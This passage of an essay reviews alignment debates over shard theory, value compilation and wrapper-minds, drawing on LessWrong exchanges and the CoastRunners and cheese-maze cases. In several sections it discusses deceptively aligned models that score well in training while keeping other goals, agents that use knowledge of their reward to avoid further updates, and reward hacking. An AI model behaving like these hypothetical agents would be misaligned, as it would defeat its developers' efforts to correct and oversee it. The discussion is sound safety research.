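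Suppose, for example, that the planner maximizes a weighted sum in which the concern for people has a weight of 10 and the rival goal has a weight of 1. Leaving people alone scores 0. A harm that the concern doesn't cover adds 0 for that concern and 1 for the rival goal, so the planner chooses the harm. Raising the concern's weight to 1,000 wouldn't change the choice, because the harm would still add 0 for that concern.

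If the gap is only partial, and the concern registers the harm at a fraction d of its full seriousness, the total is 1 − 10d, and the planner chooses the harm only when d is below 0.1. With a weight of 1,000 instead of 10, d would have to be below 0.001. A strong but imperfect concern therefore protects people from every harm it registers to a reasonable degree. Ruthenis's demand for perfection is too strict for those harms, but justified for harms the concern misses completely.

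Turner asked why a shard that values humans would ever bid for plans in which people die. Ruthenis answered that it wouldn't, but that in an advanced agent the planner's interpretation of the shards matters more than their bids. A concern for people would also probably cover death, and its gaps are more likely to involve harms that never came up in training, such as a new way of altering people's minds.

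Even a shard with no gaps might not be safe, because the planner could merge it with something else and then trade humanity away, as the vain man trades a car for a yacht. Dalcy objected that merged values should still produce good behaviour in familiar situations, including not killing everyone, since training rewarded that behaviour. Ruthenis replied that they need not do so once the planner was in control instead of training. For example, a camper who is sure that a forest has no predators will ignore the urge to turn round at a noise, even though obeying that urge was right in every earlier forest.

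The camper, however, is correcting a mistaken belief about danger. An AI that dropped its concern for humans would also have to judge that this concern had only ever been a means to something else. The post shows how it could reach that conclusion, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Ruthenis concluded that developers should leave essentially none of the alignment work to training or to the AI's own reflection. Ruthenis proposed that they instead wait until the planner forms, delete all the heuristics, find either human values or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in the world-model, and aim the planner directly at it. This would deliberately create a wrapper-mind and avoid value compilation, but success would depend entirely on finding exactly the right concept.

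### Who controls the planner, and does it maximize?

Turner did not see why heuristics would "lose control" to the planner. In the post, they control it at first by determining which problems it works on, as when pain makes someone think only about stopping it. They also bias its search, as when fear keeps a person from considering certain plans, and they can override its answer, as when someone staggers back from a threat. As training gives the planner more computing power and the ability to set its own problems, the heuristics have less control over it.

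Turner, who expects the planner to develop from the heuristics, thought that increasingly general shards would keep directing it. On this view the agent still reflects, but it does so to serve its existing values. Ruthenis replied that shards wouldn't choose to be merged but that training instils the merging process, a claim that needs its own defence.

Dalcy noticed that gradient starvation, which the October essay relies on, could count against value compilation. If heuristics that use the planner already earn most of the available reward, training puts little pressure on the agent to represent its contextual goals explicitly, and the heuristics keep controlling its behavior. Dalcy saw this as a point where Ruthenis's model and shard theory might diverge. Ruthenis answered that the heuristics would fail in a sufficiently varied set of training environments, so whether value compilation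 happens depends on how varied training is.

Turner's other main objection was that an agent can have a utility function without trying to maximize it everywhere. The agent might use the function only as a "contextual yardstick" for choosing between opportunities to get ice cream and to make diamonds. Turner was rejecting the last step of a common argument, which holds that smart agents will be coherent, that coherent agents have a utility function, and that they will therefore look for whatever makes it as large as possible. In a separate comment, Turner pointed out that a planner that really searched for the surest way to get ice cream might spend all its money hiring friends to buy some from different shops.

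When asked what value compilation would do to an agent with a diamond-shard and an ice-cream-shard, Ruthenis conceded that the two wouldn't merge and that the agent would pursue a weighted sum of both. The ice-cream-shard might stop responding at 1,000 ice creams, so the agent would have no use for more. The planner also considers its own time and effort, and could satisfice, which means considering a few plans and picking one that is good enough.

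These concessions came with reservations. An agent with a capped goal might try to maximize its chance of reaching the cap and staying there. Some goals, such as having as many diamonds as possible, have no cap. And a very intelligent agent might find extreme plans so easily that the first one it thought of would be close to the maximum.

In the example with weights of 10 and 1, a cap on the rival goal makes no difference, because one unit of harm is enough to determine the planner's choice. Satisficing helps more, because a planner that considers only a handful of ordinary plans may never come across the harmful one. A planner that looks for the highest total will find it if it searches well enough. Whether gaps in a concern for people are dangerous therefore depends mainly on how the planner searches, which Turner and Ruthenis did not settle.

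### Related arguments from Soares and Ngo

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had similarly argued in October 2022, in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, that what an AI's shards turn into depends heavily on how it resolves conflicts between them. Someone who could never kill a hundred thousand people one by one might still be able to drop a bomb on them. If they noticed this conflict, they could resolve it by caring more about distant people or less about nearby ones. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet side with the unease on reflection. Such cases are a problem for Ruthenis's rule that goals trade off by strength, and they make the result even harder to predict.

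Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process much like value compilation, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to science, where evolutionary theory explained most animal behaviour as examples of traits that increase genetic fitness. In *ricraz's shortform*, Ngo, who posts as ricraz, also criticizes shard theory for treating shards as little more than thermostats. Ngo likes the idea of shards because it allows for a gradual spectrum from simple heuristics to agents, but thinks shard theory needs to explain how shards move along that spectrum. Ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, might combine into a part of the mind that single-mindedly pursues utilitarian goals.

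In the comments on *Value systematization*, Ruthenis wrote that the November model was almost identical to Ngo's but that a simpler explanation now seemed better. In this explanation, people think about the world at several levels, from individuals to groups to countries. When they reason at a higher level, they translate their values into that level's terms, so that liking Bob and Alice becomes liking people. An ideal agent would do this only for convenience. If it loved Alice and Bob and was planning on the scale of countries, it might try to improve the whole economy, but for their sake. Humans tend to forget which value came first and drift towards the abstract one.

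Ngo agreed about the ideal agent but thought forgetting was only part of the explanation for humans. Concrete values are often too vague to settle hard cases, such as what counts as lying, and people adopt broader ones to make sense of them. One commenter asked why an agent would see this vagueness as a problem instead of going with whatever felt strongest at the time. Another pointed out that chess experts do the opposite, adding more exceptions to their rules as they improve.

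Ruthenis's revised explanation is much more favorable to shard theory than the original. In the November post, an AI that merges two goals gives up the originals, which is how it could come to trade humanity away. If the abstract goal is instead only a convenient summary, an AI that began by caring about particular people would keep caring about them unless its values drifted as human values do.

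## Whether training favours a single governing goal

Value compilation happens while an agent reflects on its values. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues separately that training would push an agent towards a single goal even without such reflection. It claims that any sufficiently strong agent found by a greedy process would explicitly represent the base objective R and pursue only that.

### The argument from varied environments

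Ruthenis grants that many tasks don't require a single governing goal. A calculator does arithmetic without pursuing anything, and in richer environments a collection of shards can together form a good proxy for R. But suppose training keeps moving the agent between very different environments, including some it has never seen. Whatever proxy the shards form will diverge from R in at least one of them, and training will correct the agent there. Ruthenis argues that only an agent aimed at R itself would need no more correction.

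The October essay relied on gradient starvation, which lasts only while the proxies keep working. Varied training makes the proxies fail more often, so the December argument describes a force that acts against gradient starvation.

The second claim depends on scarcity. In some episodes the agent has barely enough resources to score well, and if it spends any of them on another goal, it fails. Training then weakens that goal in proportion to how distracting it was, and strengthens any tendency to gather resources that could serve R. This produces an agent that maximizes R at the expense of everything else.

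This step is weaker than the first. A goal that switches off when resources are short does not lower the score in those episodes, and shards are supposed to switch on and off in this way. Someone who paints at weekends but stops during a crisis at work handles the crisis no worse. In easy episodes, the extra goal lowers the score only if more effort would keep raising the score. Scarcity therefore removes goals that interfere with R under pressure, but could leave many others in place.

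Ruthenis claims only that training pushes towards a single governing goal, not that it would produce clean wrapper-minds. He says that algorithms like SGD would "fail horribly" at giving an agent one particular intended goal. He attributes the push to the training method rather than to intelligence itself, because greedy training favours minds that already behave as the next update would have made them behave.

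### Is the argument circular?

cfoster0, whose replies appear in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, objected that the post ran together how an agent makes decisions and what it pursues. A wrapper-mind might want something that merely correlates with R. If it is smart enough, it can work out what training rewards and score as well as an agent that wants R, so training has no grounds for preferring either.

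Ruthenis answered that such an agent has essentially become an R-pursuer, differing only in the situations where it would stop pretending, and that more varied training leaves fewer of those situations. cfoster0 replied that those situations are the whole problem, because the same behaviour in training is compatible with many kinds of behaviour outside it, and developers can't train on everything. They would have to foresee the situations that the AI will bring about, so they would be trying to outthink it. The October essay supports cfoster0's point, since its deceptively aligned model scores well in training while keeping different goals.

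The next objection was that Ruthenis's argument is circular. cfoster0 could easily imagine a capable agent that had trained on R throughout and still didn't pursue it, but expected Ruthenis to dismiss any such example by saying the environments weren't varied enough or the selection wasn't strong enough. In that case the argument amounts only to the claim that selecting hard enough for an R-pursuer produces an R-pursuer.

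Ruthenis argued that training with full variety and zero loss would identify R uniquely. Real training approximates this ideal, so in his view real agents should approximate the ideal agent. Each new scenario carries information about R, which training writes into the agent. cfoster0 pointed out that this information could go into the agent's world-model without changing its goals. An agent could know the exact code of R and use that knowledge to avoid further updates.

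An agent can also escape correction without being clever. One commenter imagined a reward function that heavily rewards taking drugs. An agent that refuses ever to try them never receives that reward, so training never strengthens drug-taking, even though the agent scores lower than it could. Ruthenis treated this as another way real training falls short of the ideal, and argued that more thorough exploration would bring agents closer to it.

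That answer doesn't make the ideal a good forecast. If an agent can settle early into habits that resist further training, the result of perfect training is a poor guide to where imperfect training will stop. Ruthenis seems to have seen the difficulty, and conceded to cfoster0 that "maybe that wasn't the right frame to use".

### A generator of new heuristics

In the revised argument, the agent's memory is too limited to store all the heuristics it needs in a complex environment. It must derive new ones as it goes, so training has to build a generator of heuristics. Ruthenis argues that training would aim this generator at R, or a close proxy, and place it above the shards, where it could suppress or edit any that stopped working in a new environment.

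cfoster0 accepted the generator but saw no reason for it to be in charge. Shards could call on it when they needed something, store what it produced and carry on as before. Even the decision to use it could come from a contextual heuristic, such as "if the surroundings are unfamiliar, think about how to get back to familiar ones". cfoster0 quoted a similar point from nostalgebraist, that human abilities are general tools that can be "plugged in" to many goals and need no fixed goal to work.

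A racing example shows why a tool might even be better. If an agent has to build a fast boat to win a race, it needs to think about boats. Constantly returning to the goal of winning would distract it, and a generator that could handle only "win the race" would be useless for boatbuilding.

Ruthenis didn't dispute this, but argued that training would still shape what the agent used the generator for. Suppose an agent asks its generator in one episode for better ways to win the race, and in another for better ways to steer in circles, which it enjoys. Only the first request improves the score, so training strengthens the generator and the habit of asking it about racing. After many episodes, the agent has a powerful, flexible generator that it uses only to pursue winning or something close to it.

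cfoster0 thought that most of the improvement would carry over. Skill at solving problems in a classroom helps at work, and skill that an agent acquires while earning reward also helps with whatever else it wants. This is persuasive about the generator's ability, but Ruthenis's point concerns the habits that govern its use, and there the reward does discriminate. It discriminates only against habits that lower the score, though. An agent could keep any number of goals that usually lead to the same requests as wanting to win.

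### Acting in line with reward without representing it

A commenter questioned whether R has to be inside the agent in any form. A network might learn the rule "if the circle detector fires, move right". Its decisions would depend on round things and fit the reward it received, but would not use the reward function. The commenter didn't think it helpful to describe such a network as pursuing reward with imperfect aim. A more general form of the objection, made in another comment, is that a collection of shards that wins at every training task produces no gradient, so training creates no pressure to replace it.

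Ruthenis replied that shards that always steer towards R amount to an R-pursuing wrapper-mind, while shards that don't will score worse than one. But the shards only have to match R in the tasks that training contains. The dilemma therefore works only if training covers nearly everything, so the argument again depends on the ideal case.

Part of the disagreement was about what R meant. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, for instance by taking the reward for eating pizza without eating any. Ruthenis expected training to instil G, the natural goal that the rewards imply, rather than produce a reward optimizer. In a boat-racing game with rewards for winning, G is winning the race, even if the game later moves into space or requires the agent to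 design the ship.

cfoster0 doubted that a reward function implies a goal on its own. When someone trains a dog to sit by giving it treats, the treats work because the dog already does something close to sitting, likes treats and tries out different behaviours. What the rewards teach depends on the learner as well as the trainer.

The learner can raise its score by coming to care about something closer to what earns reward, or by steering itself into situations where what it already cares about earns reward. cfoster0 compared the second way to mode collapse, in which an image generator learns to fool a detector of fake images by producing only the few kinds of picture it is already good at. In one of cfoster0's invented examples, a chatbot relies on Google for its searches and so gives worse results to Chinese-language users. The reward then favours English over Mandarin, and the chatbot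 learns to steer conversations into English whenever it can.

### Can an agent get better at what it wants?

The two then found a more specific disagreement. Ruthenis imagined a boat that gets reward only for winning but has come to value making artful loops, or donuts, on the way. At the end of a race, training strengthens everything that led to the win, including the donuts, and it strengthens them equally whether they were beautiful or clumsy. The boat therefore gets better at racing but not at making donuts. If anything, its donuts get smaller, because smaller ones let it finish sooner.

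Ruthenis concluded from this that until an agent is clever enough to manipulate its own training, it can become more capable only in ways that the reward favours. If its goals drifted from what the reward favours, its abilities would stop growing and it would never become generally intelligent.

cfoster0 replied that reward at the end of an episode isn't the only thing that teaches an agent. A baby reaching for a bottle misses, sees that it has missed and adjusts, without waiting for the milk. Many reinforcement learning systems do something similar. They learn a value function, which predicts future reward from the agent's current state, and update the agent whenever the prediction changes. This is called temporal-difference learning. Networks with memory can also improve within a single episode without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. A boat with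 such a memory could practise its donuts before heading for the finish, and the reward for winning would then strengthen the practised version.

Ruthenis had two doubts about in-context learning. First, the reward would favour boats that got better at learning to race, but would neither favour nor penalise getting better at learning to make donuts. Second, racing would improve both within and between episodes, while donut-making would improve only within them and so fall behind.

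Ruthenis's crux was whether models could quickly learn to improve at things the reward doesn't favour. If they could, Ruthenis would have to reconsider the whole account of how values form, "likely in favour of mainline shard-theory views". cfoster0 thought a weaker condition would be enough. An agent's own goals need not conflict with reward while it is learning, since general problem-solving skill serves both. The agent might also acquire no context-independent values until it was already good at problem-solving, and then the question would be whether training could instil R before the agent outpaced the training process.

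In-context learning exists, as cfoster0 noted, and it can appear in networks that nobody specifically trained to do it. That removes one reason to doubt shard theory's picture. It doesn't show that an agent would use in-context learning to cultivate private goals, and the example of the boat that practises its donuts is hypothetical.

### Where the two sides converged

Late in the exchange, cfoster0 listed ways in which Ruthenis's position now differed from the post. As cfoster0 understood it:

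- Ruthenis was describing how agents behave in training, and no longer claiming that they have the structure of wrapper-minds.
- An agent's goals would either move closer to what training rewards or its abilities would stop growing.
- The goal would be a natural reading of what R was for, and not R itself.
- All of this applied where reward at the end of an episode was the only source of updates.

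cfoster0 was somewhat sceptical of most of these claims but no longer disagreed "all that much". Ruthenis accepted that the last was a real change, having not considered other kinds of training when writing the post. cfoster0, however, doubted that training of that kind could produce an advanced agent in the first place, in which case the claim they nearly agreed on might apply to very little.

Ruthenis also accepted another commenter's much milder summary of the post, in which varied training is one of several pressures towards wrapper-minds. Shard theorists could accept this summary too.

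They still disagreed about structure. Ruthenis described an agent that has played enough games to win at one it has never seen. It explores, works out the rules, and then some part of it produces a suitable goal for this game. Since the game is new, that part can't just look up a stored goal. Ruthenis concluded that that part must contain a general notion of winning, or something close to it.

This goal-producing part looked "exactly like a bunch of shards" to cfoster0. For example, an agent that sees armed players in red and blue tries shooting at players of the other colour because that worked in similar games. If the way to win were to stand still for 30 seconds, even an agent with a general desire to win would have to find that out by trial and error.

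But in cfoster0's description, the agent shoots only tentatively until it can check that this brings it "closer to seeming-win". To check that, it needs some idea of winning that isn't tied to shooting. Ruthenis has the stronger argument here, although an agent can use such an idea to judge its progress without making it the goal that all its other goals serve.

cfoster0 suggested a way to tell the difference. Animals eat, rest, mate and flee from predators, all of which tend to spread their genes. Suppose an animal learned that it could clone itself. If it wanted to spread its genes, the news would change everything it did, but if it wanted only food, rest and the rest of the list, it would carry on as before. The equivalent for an AI would be to offer it a new way of achieving the general goal that satisfied none of its usual contextual ones.

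### Is explicit optimization worth the cost?

Another commenter doubted that agents which search directly for the best action could compete in complex environments, because learned heuristics need far less computation. Ruthenis answered that an agent can plan at a high level and leave the details to heuristics. Someone who decides to make coffee doesn't plan each movement of their hand. This is a good reply to the objection about computation, but it doesn't settle whether the high-level planning serves one goal or many.

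When asked about humans, Ruthenis said they aren't wrapper-minds, though each use of their planning ability works like one. People can choose to act like wrapper-minds for a while, for example to earn their first million dollars. Most don't, partly because they value being inconsistent and letting their goals change. An AI that valued this too would have a reason to resist becoming a wrapper-mind, and the December argument depends on training removing that reason.

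In the 2023 AXRP interview, the interviewer asked Pope whether a more deliberately engineered approach to AI might give developers finer control, just as a camera controls every pixel better than most painters could. Pope thought the analogy broke down because the alternative to deep learning would be something like an explicit, direct search for the best actions, which barely exists. That makes it less likely that developers would build a wrapper-mind by hand, but it doesn't address Ruthenis's claim that ordinary training would produce something similar.

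None of Pope's LessWrong posts up to February 2024 is titled as a reply to Ruthenis, but the title of one from August 2022, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, bears on the argument. The December post treats evolution and SGD as two examples of the same greedy process, so it has less support if that analogy fails.

### What existing systems can show

Most of the examples in the exchange are hypothetical, but the boat comes from a real case. An AI playing the racing game CoastRunners learned to circle in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. cfoster0 used it to show how an early habit can reinforce itself and crowd out others. Ruthenis noticed that the game rewarded hitting objects, not winning, so the AI was doing what its reward favoured. The case shows that R can differ from what developers intended, but it isn't evidence against the claim that varied training moves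 an agent towards R.

Ruthenis's example was a network that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the upper right corner during training, and the network learned to head for that corner even when the cheese was later placed elsewhere. Ruthenis predicted that with enough variety in training it would learn to seek cheese instead, and eventually to recognize alien cheese in a maze with strange geometry. The experiment supports the idea that uniform training produces proxies. But even a network that always found the cheese would fit both accounts, because replacing one proxy with a better goal is different from merging many goals into one.

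In a separate discussion, cfoster0 noted that people had once thought playing games, proving theorems and understanding language would require general, agentic intelligence, but engineers then built systems that did these things without it. This suggested to cfoster0 that developers knew how to build systems that complete tasks, but not systems that pursue open-ended goals. Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, replied that existing systems stuck to their tasks only because they weren't general enough, and that this would probably change once developers built capable agents that act in natural environments. The remarks predate today's AI agents, which weakens cfoster0's evidence but doesn't show that the newer systems have a single goal.

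How much we can learn from such systems depends partly on whether general intelligence has a sharp threshold. If it does, systems below the threshold may be a poor guide to those above it. cfoster0 doubted that any such threshold was left to cross and asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if there weren't one. Ruthenis replied that without one, animals would be expected to differ much more in how they think. Octopuses, for example, would often do things that benefited them for reasons no human could work out. Instead, people always seem able to understand why an animal's plan succeeds. This is weak evidence, because people might not recognize a skill they couldn't understand.
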